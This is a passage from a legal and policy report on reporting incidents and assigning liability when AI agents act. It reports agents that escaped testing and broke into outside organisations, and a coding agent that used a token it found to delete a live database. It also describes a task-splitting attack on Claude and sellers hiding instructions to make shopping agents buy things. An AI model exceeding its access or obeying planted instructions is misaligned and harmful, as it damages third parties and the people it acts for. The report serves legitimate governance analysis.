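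Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their agents had hacked outside companies after someone mistakenly left them with internet access during tests. Google also disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations. A Wall Street Journal headline put the number at three companies. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists all four developers among those with such cases that summer.

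OpenAI breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government only heard about it in September, according to Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Developer | When it happened | Who was affected | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
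| OpenAI | June 2026 | Australian Medicare data portal | Australian government, in September |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face | The public, in July; OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic | During earlier tests | Outside companies | The public, after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | During a security test | An outside company | The public, by early August |
| Google | Made public that summer | Three companies | The public, through Google's disclosure |

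The delays have more than one cause. Anthropic and Meta did not notice their incidents when they happened. Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, a post for a security company, that they came to light through a later review of 141,000 test runs and a notice from a testing partner. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have helped in these cases. It might have helped in Australia if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September, because the longest deadline in Article 73 is fifteen days and the Australian government waited about three months.

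These cases are good evidence that developers can lose control of their own agents, and that this can affect organisations that never chose to deal with an agent. They are weaker evidence about failures of interaction, because one company ran all the agents involved and they mostly dealt with ordinary computer systems. In terms of the kettle order, one firm held the most important log and had an obvious place to start looking. A failure between the agents of three firms would be harder to find and report, so the absence of such failures from the list doesn't show that they are rare.

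### What reports chosen by companies can show

The companies decided which of these incidents to publish, when, and in what detail. Such reports can establish that something happened, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. Other developers can also learn from them what to look for.

They can't show how often it happens. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The true number depends on what share the company detected and what share of those it published:

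true number = published cases ÷ (share detected × share published)

OpenAI's list of 19 cases could reflect a total of about 21, if it detected 90% of its cases and published all of those, or 380, if it detected 20% and published a quarter of those. The list gives no reason to think either total is more likely. Johnson reports an informed guess by many researchers at the frontier companies that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

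For the same reason, the lists can't be used to rank companies. A developer that reviews all its old test runs will find more incidents than one that never looks, and so will seem worse. The lists also favour failures that people are more likely to notice. A company may complain if an agent breaks into its systems, but when two agents keep a price high, customers never know what they should have paid.

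A complete review is more informative than a selection of cases because it lets reviewers estimate how often incidents occur. If they go through 141,000 runs and find no incident of a certain kind, they can be about 95% confident, by a standard approximation, that the rate is below 3 in 141,000, or one in 47,000. This holds only for runs like those in the review, and only if the reviewers would have recognised an incident. Software probably does most of the checking. The president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to review.

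Outside checks would help. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers work with independent auditors, and Johnson notes complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and where the EU was affected, which suggests that the companies' public reports don't answer these questions. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about themselves.

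### One system, one provider

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that each incident involves a single system and a single occurrence. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Their examples include the German petrol stations, the flash crash of 2010 and a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. In the cyberattack, the attackers split the operation into tasks that each looked innocent and had Claude carry them out one at a time, so no single task would clearly have been a reportable incident.

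The Act's wording is broader than this criticism suggests. It covers an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, so a provider could report an incident in which its system was one cause among several. But the provider might never find out about the incident. In the kettle order, the sales agent's provider would see a low score and a correctly applied rule in its log and conclude that nothing had gone wrong. Broader wording would not fix this, because the provider would still lack the scoring service's log.

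The cyberattack is a stronger reason to change the guidance than the petrol stations are. Anthropic's model carried out all the tasks, so Anthropic could connect them, and a rule that treats related events as one incident would be workable. In the petrol station case, a reporting duty would require a software supplier to recognise a market outcome that economists took years to establish. Competition authorities already look for such patterns and would probably do it better than a product safety regulator.

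Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complain that users, researchers and whistleblowers have no structured way to report an incident. They seem to be right. The Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority and extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, but both provisions concern infringements of the Act, and an incident can occur without one. Outsiders' reports would be especially useful for failures between firms, because an authority could notice, as no provider could, that the retailer, the supplier and the scoring service had each reported something minor with the same job number on it.

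### What victims need to know

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the American practices neglect the organisations that agents harm and leave them dangerously exposed. However, one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and the agencies list it before notifying the government. They also advise developers to set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident, which would help a company that finds a strange agent in its systems and doesn't know whom to call.

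All of this is voluntary, and the document is written for the organisation whose agent misbehaved, so it gives the victim no right to see that organisation's logs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after the event, from incident response, in which the people affected work together to contain the damage as it happens. A report that reaches a regulator on the fifteenth day may improve future rules, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know immediately which files an agent copied and whether the agent still has access. The victim will also need the other organisation's logs to prove any later claim for its losses.

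The channel also depends on the victim being able to tell whose agent it was. This is easy when agents identify themselves, but an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to have signed its requests. The victim may then have only its own records of the exchange, and the developer may not know that anyone needs the developer's records.

### What fuller logs would cost

Storage is not a major obstacle to keeping these records. If a company's agents make 60,000 calls an hour, they make about 526 million a year. At 20 kilobytes a call, the records would take up about 10.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Saving everything the model had read before each call would take far more space, though most of that text repeats from one call to the next.

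Privacy is a more serious concern. An agent's inputs may include a customer's address, medical needs or entire mailbox, and a log that preserves them creates a second copy that a thief could steal or an employer could browse. A shared identifier could also be used to track people, just as a permanent agent ID could. Giving each job a new number mostly prevents this tracking, while still letting an investigator link the firms that worked on one order.

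Firms also have secrets to protect. The retailer's log contains its limit of £24, and a supplier that read it would quote more than £23.10 from then on. The supplier's log contains its rule for bad risks. SCHUFA refused to disclose the weights behind its scores to protect the same kind of secret. If two competing suppliers put their logs into a common database to make investigations easier, they would be giving each other their prices, which competition law forbids.

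Firms can reduce these drawbacks by keeping their logs separate until something goes wrong. Each firm would store its own log and share only the job numbers and hashes. After an incident, an independent investigator would ask each firm for the entries with the relevant job number. For the kettle order, the investigator would need six entries, and could tell the retailer that it paid more because of another company's score without revealing the supplier's threshold. This only works if somebody can compel a firm to open its log. The contract can provide for that under a shared framework, but on the open web the retailer would have to persuade the supplier or go to court.

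The remaining conflict is over how long to keep the logs. Data protection law bars firms from holding personal data for longer than they need it, while the AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The AI Act sets no minimum for an ordinary purchase. A firm that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none left from June by the time the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach. One compromise is to delete the inputs early and keep the times, job numbers and hashes for years. An investigator could still find out which firms took part, but often not why their agents acted as they did.

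## Who is liable for what agents do

Suppose an investigator has put the three logs together, and the retailer now knows why it paid £1,600 too much for its kettles. It must still ask whether the deal its agent made is binding, whether anyone owes it compensation, and whether a court or regulator could punish anyone. These are separate questions, because a firm may have to honour a bad deal and still have a claim for its loss, and it may owe compensation for a mistake that no prosecutor would pursue.

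An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. Only legal persons, such as humans and companies, can owe duties, make contracts or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. Courts therefore have to link whatever an agent does to a person or company.

### Who is bound by a deal

A contract requires agreement, but under US law the retailer's agent could accept the supplier's price without anyone at the retailer knowing it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. E-SIGN, a federal law passed in 2000, adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. The 1999 act's drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but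 they noted in their commentary that AI might produce programs that learn and act autonomously, and they left room for courts to adapt.

UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, has published a more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The commission adopted it in July 2024, and it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Its main rules are these:

- A contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the actions that formed it.
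- An automated action counts as the action of whoever the parties have agreed on or, if they have agreed nothing, of the person who uses the system for that purpose. This holds even if the outcome was unexpected.
- A party cannot rely on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it, and the first party knew or should have known that it was unexpected. (Countries may leave this rule out.)
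- Using an automated system does not excuse anyone from complying with other laws.

Under these rules the retailer has to honour the order. The rule on unexpected actions doesn't help the retailer, because a buyer who sets a limit of £24 can reasonably expect to pay £23.90. Payment in advance gives the retailer a slightly better argument if the buyer never mentioned it, but the supplier asked for it openly and had no reason to think it would surprise the retailer. UNCITRAL also stresses that identifying the person behind an action doesn't settle who is liable for its consequences.

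### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The rule on unexpected actions matters more when programs trade at an absurd price. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether two programs had made binding contracts at about 250 times the market rate.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the orders that kept the market supplied. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so fewer orders were available. Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money as people who might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it had too little market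 data. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew about it. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until the morning after.

Four of the five judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether the programmer meant to exploit this. They looked to the programmer because both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so they could trace the output to the person who had determined it. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm in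 unusual conditions, so the trades stood. The majority also doubted that this was the kind of mistake that could undo the trades, since the customers were wrong about how the exchange would work and not about the terms of a contract.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing: "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, in an email to Quoine with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority replied that both sides had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to check the terms before a trade went through, and that a court should not add that check afterwards.

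### When no programmer wrote the behaviour

The majority's method depends on someone having decided what the program would do. Suppose the supplier's sales agent misplaces a decimal point and quotes 23.1p per kettle, and the purchasing agent accepts. The retailer gets £46,200 worth of kettles for £462. The developer of the purchasing agent's model never thought about kettles, and the buyer wrote only a maximum price. Neither knew that such a quote could only be a mistake, so a strict reading of the test would require the supplier to deliver. If the buyer had read the quote, the supplier could probably have avoided the contract, so a firm could improve its legal position by making sure that nobody reads the quotes its agent receives.

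Parts of the test can still be applied to agents. The majority counted as relevant anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned at any time before the contract. If weekly reports show the retailer that its agent keeps accepting obvious pricing mistakes, and the retailer leaves it running, a court could find that the retailer knew about the mistakes. An instruction to accept mispriced offers before the seller notices would be even clearer evidence. The court also treats wilful blindness as knowledge, which might cover a firm that switched off its alerts for odd prices.

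The agent's own output is harder to classify. Before accepting, the model might have written "this is probably a typing error". A court could compare this to an unopened letter in the retailer's office, or decide that nobody knew anything because no person had read it. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances of its use, but dropped it and left the matter to judges.

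Some lawyers question whether such an agent can express its user's intention. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm are too weak a sign of intent to support a contractual promise. Under this view, the retailer could keep its good deals and disown its bad ones. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that third parties could never rely on agents if this were the rule.

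Mance's test suits language-model agents better because it doesn't need a programmer. Any reasonable trader would see that a price of 23.1p was a mistake, but might take £12 for a clearance price. The test would therefore undo only gross errors, and firms that want more protection have to agree on it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, provides standard terms for such agreements. The terms have to be part of the contract. Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this gave it no right to do so.

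### Many hands

The retailer has to honour its order, so it will look for somebody to compensate it. It then faces the problem of many hands, in which several people or firms together cause a harm but each one's part is too small or too remote for them to be blamed. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this problem among public officials in 1980, and a policy brief from the think tank interface applies it to the companies that develop, integrate and deploy AI agents.

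In the kettle order, the scoring service confused two companies, but the supplier had sent it only a name, not the company number that would have distinguished them. The retailer's limit then let the wrong price through. Other firms may also be involved, since *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a market in which companies that sell agents depend on other companies for the models. Each firm can defend what it did. Better records would show who did what, but would not make any of those actions blameworthy.

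Spreading the loss among everyone involved can make harm more likely. Suppose such a mix-up happens once in 1,000 orders and costs £1,600, an average of £1.60 per order, and the scoring service could prevent it by checking company numbers for 5p per order. If the service bears the whole loss, it will pay for the check. If forty firms share the loss equally, the service bears only 4p per order and saves money by not checking. Placing the loss on one firm can therefore prevent more harm than dividing it fairly, provided the firm held liable is able to prevent the mix-up.

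### Four grounds for compensation

Under fault-based liability, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the harm by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would. Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss in these claims. In *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), the English Court of Appeal refused to find that a credit agency owes a duty of care to the people whose data it holds, partly because data protection law already covers them. But that law protects only individuals. The woman who runs a kitchen shop in her own name might get compensation for an inaccurate record, but the retailer would not, because it is a company.

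Contract law does not cover the loss either. The retailer lost the money but has no contract with the scoring service, and the supplier, which does have one, earned an extra £1,600.

A legislature could make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable for the harm it does to others, which means they would have to pay even without proof that they were careless. If the rule covered financial loss, the supplier would refund the £1,600 and could then try to recover it from the scoring service under their contract. The retailer would have to deal with only one firm. But the supplier would be paying for someone else's mistake, and firms facing many such claims might stop using helpful agents.

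Product liability is a form of strict liability for defective products. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that it developed around physical goods, so it applies awkwardly to software.

Agency law governs people who act for others. A principal must honour deals that an agent was authorised to make, and an employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work. Authority includes whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an assistant who must get a document to another city by 9 a.m. may choose a $150 courier over a $75 one. A court could similarly ask whether a reasonable purchasing clerk would have agreed to pay in advance. The retailer might recover the loss from a clerk who exceeded their authority, but it can't recover anything from software.

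*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally be agents in this sense. The relationship requires both sides to consent, which software cannot do, but courts can still reason by analogy.

In the table, the user is the person who gives the agent its task, such as the retailer's buyer or someone who shops through an assistant.

| Basis | Developer | Deployer | User | The wrong order |
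|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Pays for careless training or release | Pays for careless choice, set-up or supervision | Pays for careless instructions | The retailer probably bears the loss |
| Strict liability | Pays if the law puts the risk there | Pays if the law puts the risk there | Seldom pays | The supplier might pay, then claim from the scoring service |
| Product liability | Pays for a defective product or component | Pays if it substantially altered the product | Usually the one who claims | No claim, as the retailer lost only money |
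| Agency law, by analogy | Not bound unless the agent acts for it | Bound if the agent acts for it | Bound if the agent acts for the user | The retailer is bound, as the price was under its limit |

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has removed much of the doubt about software by expressly covering it, including AI systems. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free open-source software developed outside a business. The manufacturers of the finished product and of a defective component can both be liable, so a claim might reach the company that developed an agent's model.

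Several provisions suit interacting agents. In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The claimant can demand relevant evidence, and if the defendant withholds it, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them without having to prove each one's share. The companies must then divide the cost among themselves.

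The directive's weakness is that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. A hospital patient harmed by the nine-agent team's sepsis program could claim against the company that sold the program. But the retailer couldn't claim, and neither could customers who overpaid because two pricing agents had learned not to compete.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped in some of the remaining cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and presuming that a proven fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission has since withdrawn it, as AIhub notes, so claims outside the product rules depend on each country's own law. The directive would probably not have created a duty of care towards the retailer where national law recognised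 none.

### The excuse that the AI did it

Some defendants have tried to disclaim responsibility for their AI systems. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount in 2022, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and dismissed the argument that users can check the facts themselves.

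California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. Child-safety groups sponsored the bill, and two business associations, TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

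The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be mostly preventive, since an analysis for the California Legislature found no defendant who had succeeded with the forbidden defence. None of the firms in the kettle order needs that defence. The supplier would blame the scoring service, which would reply that the supplier sent only a name, and AB 316 permits both arguments. A lawyer could also rephrase the forbidden defence as a claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and judges will have to decide when the two are the same.

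Anita Srinivasan (2026) criticises the statute for assuming a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, which multi-agent systems do not fit. Srinivasan wants legislators to act before harm forces courts to improvise, by requiring that agents' actions be traceable. In the kettle order example, traceability would secure the evidence but would not create a legal claim.

### Should the deployer alone pay?

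The simplest rule would make only the deployer liable to the victim. The deployer picks the task, the tools and the limits, and the victim usually knows who the deployer is. If a flaw in the model caused the harm, the deployer can seek compensation from the developer under their contract. This rule would even have covered the agents that escaped from testing in 2026, because their developers were running them and so were also the deployers.

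However, the rule relies on contracts that small deployers can't negotiate. A developer's standard terms commonly cap what it will pay, and a shop with a few thousand pounds cannot compensate someone who is seriously harmed. One flaw in a model can also affect thousands of deployers, none of which can repair it. The rule is also unclear when several firms deploy software that contributes to a loss. In the kettle order, the retailer's agent accepted the price, the supplier's agent set it, and the scoring service's program caused the error. "The deployer pays" could mean any of the three firms, including the retailer, which was the victim.

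*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, above all for model developers. The EU's product rules narrow those gaps for injuries and damaged property, but the developer of the supplier's model would owe the retailer nothing for the £1,600, which is right if the model worked as it should. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that AI companies should answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A 2024 paper by Weil proposed strict liability for especially dangerous AI activities, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in cases that came close to a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Those proposals make most sense for escaped agents and more serious dangers, and would do little for a retailer that overpaid.

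By contrast, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI largely fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch sees distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties, and he recommends refinements instead of an overhaul. But systems of interacting agents are complex almost by definition, so the exception for complex systems may include many of the cases this report covers.

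Desai and Riedl doubt that penalties are the right place to start, because software does not fear a lawsuit as a human agent does. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and argue that ordinary commercial software already prevents many of them. In one of their scenarios, a historian tells an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and sets no maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, after two sellers' pricing programs have driven up the price. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. Alerts can flag smaller mistakes, and chargebacks can reverse the card payments. Sellers and banks can also refuse an agent whose purchases cause too many disputes.

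These safeguards work well against large, visible errors. But the kettle order passed them all, because the price was under the limit, the payment was genuine and nobody saw anything to dispute. Desai and Riedl also argue that online commerce can check a buyer's ability to pay better than a seller dealing with a human agent can, but this was the check that went wrong in the kettle order.

Riedl and Desai do not regard software as complete protection. In a shorter paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), they fault computer science for neglecting third parties and the duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first. They want developers to train AI agents to meet a similar standard. Meta's plan to collect a fee from sellers when its Muse agent helps close a sale would be a good test of that idea, because a human buying agent who secretly took such a fee could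 be required to give it to the principal.

### Insurance

Insurance can ensure victims are paid while the firms argue about fault. Under a 2018 British act, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If deployers of agents had to carry similar cover for financial loss, the supplier's insurer could refund the £1,600 and try to recover it from the scoring service. A single loss of that size is hardly worth a lawsuit, but an insurer might see the same confusion of names in hundreds of claims and have good reason to act.

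Insuring identical agents is risky because they can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of losing £50,000 through its agents. Claims average £500,000 a year whether or not the failures are linked. Independent failures will almost never cost more than £1 million in a year, but a flaw that all the agents share could cost £50 million at once. To cover that risk, the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve, so it will charge higher premiums or refuse to insure the shops.

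Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to business liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist policies for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Insurers can also require spending caps, logs and tests as conditions of cover, but they need data on past losses to know which of these work, and firms have published little of it.

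### Who can be punished

A court can order a company to pay for harm that nobody intended, but serious crimes usually require a person with a guilty state of mind. Agents make such a person harder to find. Navinder Singh Sarao, the trader who admitted to spoofing before the flash crash, had placed orders he intended to cancel. If a trading agent discovered on its own that placing and cancelling orders is profitable, prosecutors would need to show that a person had instructed it to do this or knowingly let it continue. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents, even though the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules.

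Punishing the agent would achieve nothing. Desai and Riedl warn against treating a low score as pain, though developers train models with numerical scores, some of them negative. A company can retrain or delete a model, which may prevent a repetition but doesn't deter other models.

Regulators can penalise poor controls without proving intent. British regulators fined Citigroup after a trader's $444 billion typing error, although nobody had meant any harm. Since September 2025, it has also been a crime in Britain for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud by its employees or others acting for it, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures in place. This approach would suit agents well, but the offence requires a person to commit fraud, so it probably would not cover a deception that an agent produced without human involvement.

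Self-driving cars again offer a model. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, generally makes a person in the driving seat immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The company that vouches for the system faces penalties instead, a shift that interface suggests as a parallel for AI agents. But this approach depends on a company vouching for the system before anyone can use it, and no one does that for a purchasing agent. Nothing in the kettle order would be punishable under any of these rules unless the scoring service had known for months that it was confusing companies with the same name.

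## Whether existing law is enough

Almost all the law that bears on the kettle order is older than AI agents, and many regulators and lawyers see no problem in that. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, argues that most of the harm agents do already falls under laws we have, so executives should apply those laws and write down who answers for each agent. On this view agents need no legal category of their own. The claim rests on four premises:

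1. Every agent has a person or firm behind it.
2. Somebody who suffers harm, or a regulator, can find that party.
3. Existing duties cover what the agent does.
4. Regulators have the powers and staff to enforce those duties.

All four premises have to hold for the same event, since a duty is of little use if nobody can identify the firm that owes it. But a false premise doesn't necessarily require a new legal category. If regulators lack staff, the government can hire more. If victims can't find the firm, a legislature could require agents to name their principals and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

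### A firm behind every agent

British regulators treat the first premise as settled. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA, the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its members' joint statement of 30 October 2026 sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. Richard Nevinson of the ICO had already said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

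*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. It describes a case from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its credentials. It found a token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

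Four firms were behind this agent. PocketOS gave it the task, Cursor built it, Anthropic trained the model, and the cloud provider accepted the call. The premise that somebody is responsible is true here, but it doesn't settle which of the four should have prevented the deletion.

The EU's AI Act does assign roles, but people can move from one role to another by changing what they use a general-purpose agent for. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. Suppose the woman who runs the kitchen shop asks a personal agent, sold for shopping and email, to rank forty job applicants. On a literal reading, this could make her the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Once the high-risk rules apply, she would have to document the system's design and test its accuracy, though she has never seen its code. A court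 would probably try to avoid this result, but the text offers no obvious way to do so.

A few agents may keep running after the company behind them closes. An agent with a month of prepaid computing left, for example, can keep sending messages that nobody is left to answer for, although the cloud provider could still switch it off. Such cases are too unusual to undermine the premise that someone is answerable for what an agent does.

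### Finding that firm

Licensing makes a firm easy to find. In Britain a company needs the FCA's authorisation to provide many financial services, and the FCA lists authorised firms in a public register. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the FCA published on 24 November, sets out how this applies to agents. An agent that only gives information may need no licence. A company whose agent starts transactions, moves money or arranges borrowing has to work out which of those activities require one, as Stan reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026). Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others will need it later as their makers add functions.

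The retailer's purchasing agent pays only the retailer's own bills, so this kind of licence does not apply. The supplier's sales agent offers credit to a company, but British consumer credit rules mostly protect individuals and very small partnerships. An investigator looking into either agent would therefore have no reason to check the register.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. A bank has to work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on.

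This is the closest the British material comes to a rule for agents of different firms. But it consists of questions, and the FCA prescribes no method for answering them. A bank can check a signed request or a payment mandate when the other side supplies one. If the agent logs in with its user's password, the bank may not know that an agent is involved and that the questions apply.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required an AI system that deals directly with people to make clear that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. The duty protects only humans. If the purchasing agent writes to a salesman at the supplier, he should be able to learn that he is dealing with software, but the agent need not disclose this when it sends the same message to the sales agent. Article 50 does not require it to name its principal in either case.

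Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act in the US would do more. The bill, which is the source of the suggested FTC register of trusted agents, came out as a discussion draft in June 2026 and is not binding. His office's summary presents it mainly as a way to let startups' agents compete with those of the largest technology companies (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). In return, an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee does.

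Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that competition matters because platforms already control much of what people see online and could use agents to control what people do. Independent agents could instead counter that control and help people get past dark patterns, which are designs that steer them into choices they would not otherwise make. A register built to promote competition would identify agents whose makers want access to platforms, but few others.

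### Duties towards customers

Consumer law provides the best evidence that existing rules can govern agents. On 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, the CMA (2026) published what consumer law requires of such a product. The supplier must tell people about the agent's risks and limitations, and the consequences of giving it more access or autonomy. Users must be able to control it easily, and the terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

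After discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its terms and conditions. No court was involved, and Parliament had passed no law on agents. This supports the argument that existing law is enough. However, the CMA describes the new terms only as "fairer", so outsiders can't judge how much customers gained.

All of this concerns what Meta owes its own users. Muse will also spend much of its time dealing with other companies, where the law is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, expects sellers to write content designed to influence agents. Some will only want the agent to choose their product, but others may hide instructions in a page to make it buy something its user never authorised.

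British consumer law prohibits misleading information that is likely to make an average consumer take a different decision. If only a consumer's AI agent reads the false text, it is unclear whether anyone has misled the consumer. A court could find that someone has by treating whatever the agent read as information given to its user. This would stretch the wording a little, because the statute is about how people react, and language models are misled by text that people would ignore or never see.

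English criminal law has faced this problem before, because fraud offences used to require the deception of a human mind and tricking a machine did not count. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds without human intervention. An impostor who lies to the purchasing agent about a supplier's bank details is therefore in much the same position as one who lies to a clerk. This supports the view that existing law is enough, since a 2006 law already covers the case. It also counts against that view, since Parliament first had to change the law, although the change took only one subsection and no new legal category.

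Businesses get less from these rules. Consumer law doesn't help the retailer with the £1,600, because it bought its kettles in the course of trade, and it doesn't help the owner of the kitchen shop when she buys stock. She at least has data protection law, which still applies as data passes from firm to firm, but nothing comparable exists for prices. In its November report on advertising, where one company's software may buy space from another's, the ICO says it expects assurance across the whole supply chain.

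Data protection law also has limits, some of which the ICO concedes. Stan reports that the ICO thinks current ways of training models make it hard for developers to comply with the law, a problem it has raised with the government. The ICO has also taken evidence on agents for guidance and a statutory code. Neely, who had argued earlier the same day that existing law covers most cases, accepted this as a fair correction. Neely says it is "still an open question" whether the law works well enough at the speed of these systems.

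### Between uses and models

The AI Act sorts systems by use. It bans some uses, treats others as high-risk, requires disclosure for a few more, and places few specific duties on the rest. Separately, it sorts general-purpose models by capability. Every developer of such a model must document it for companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from the model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

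An agent is a system built on a model, so rules for AI models and rules for AI systems can both apply to it, but together they leave a good deal uncovered.

| Agent | Duties that depend on use | Duties that depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's purchasing agent | Disclosure, if it deals with people | On the model's developer |
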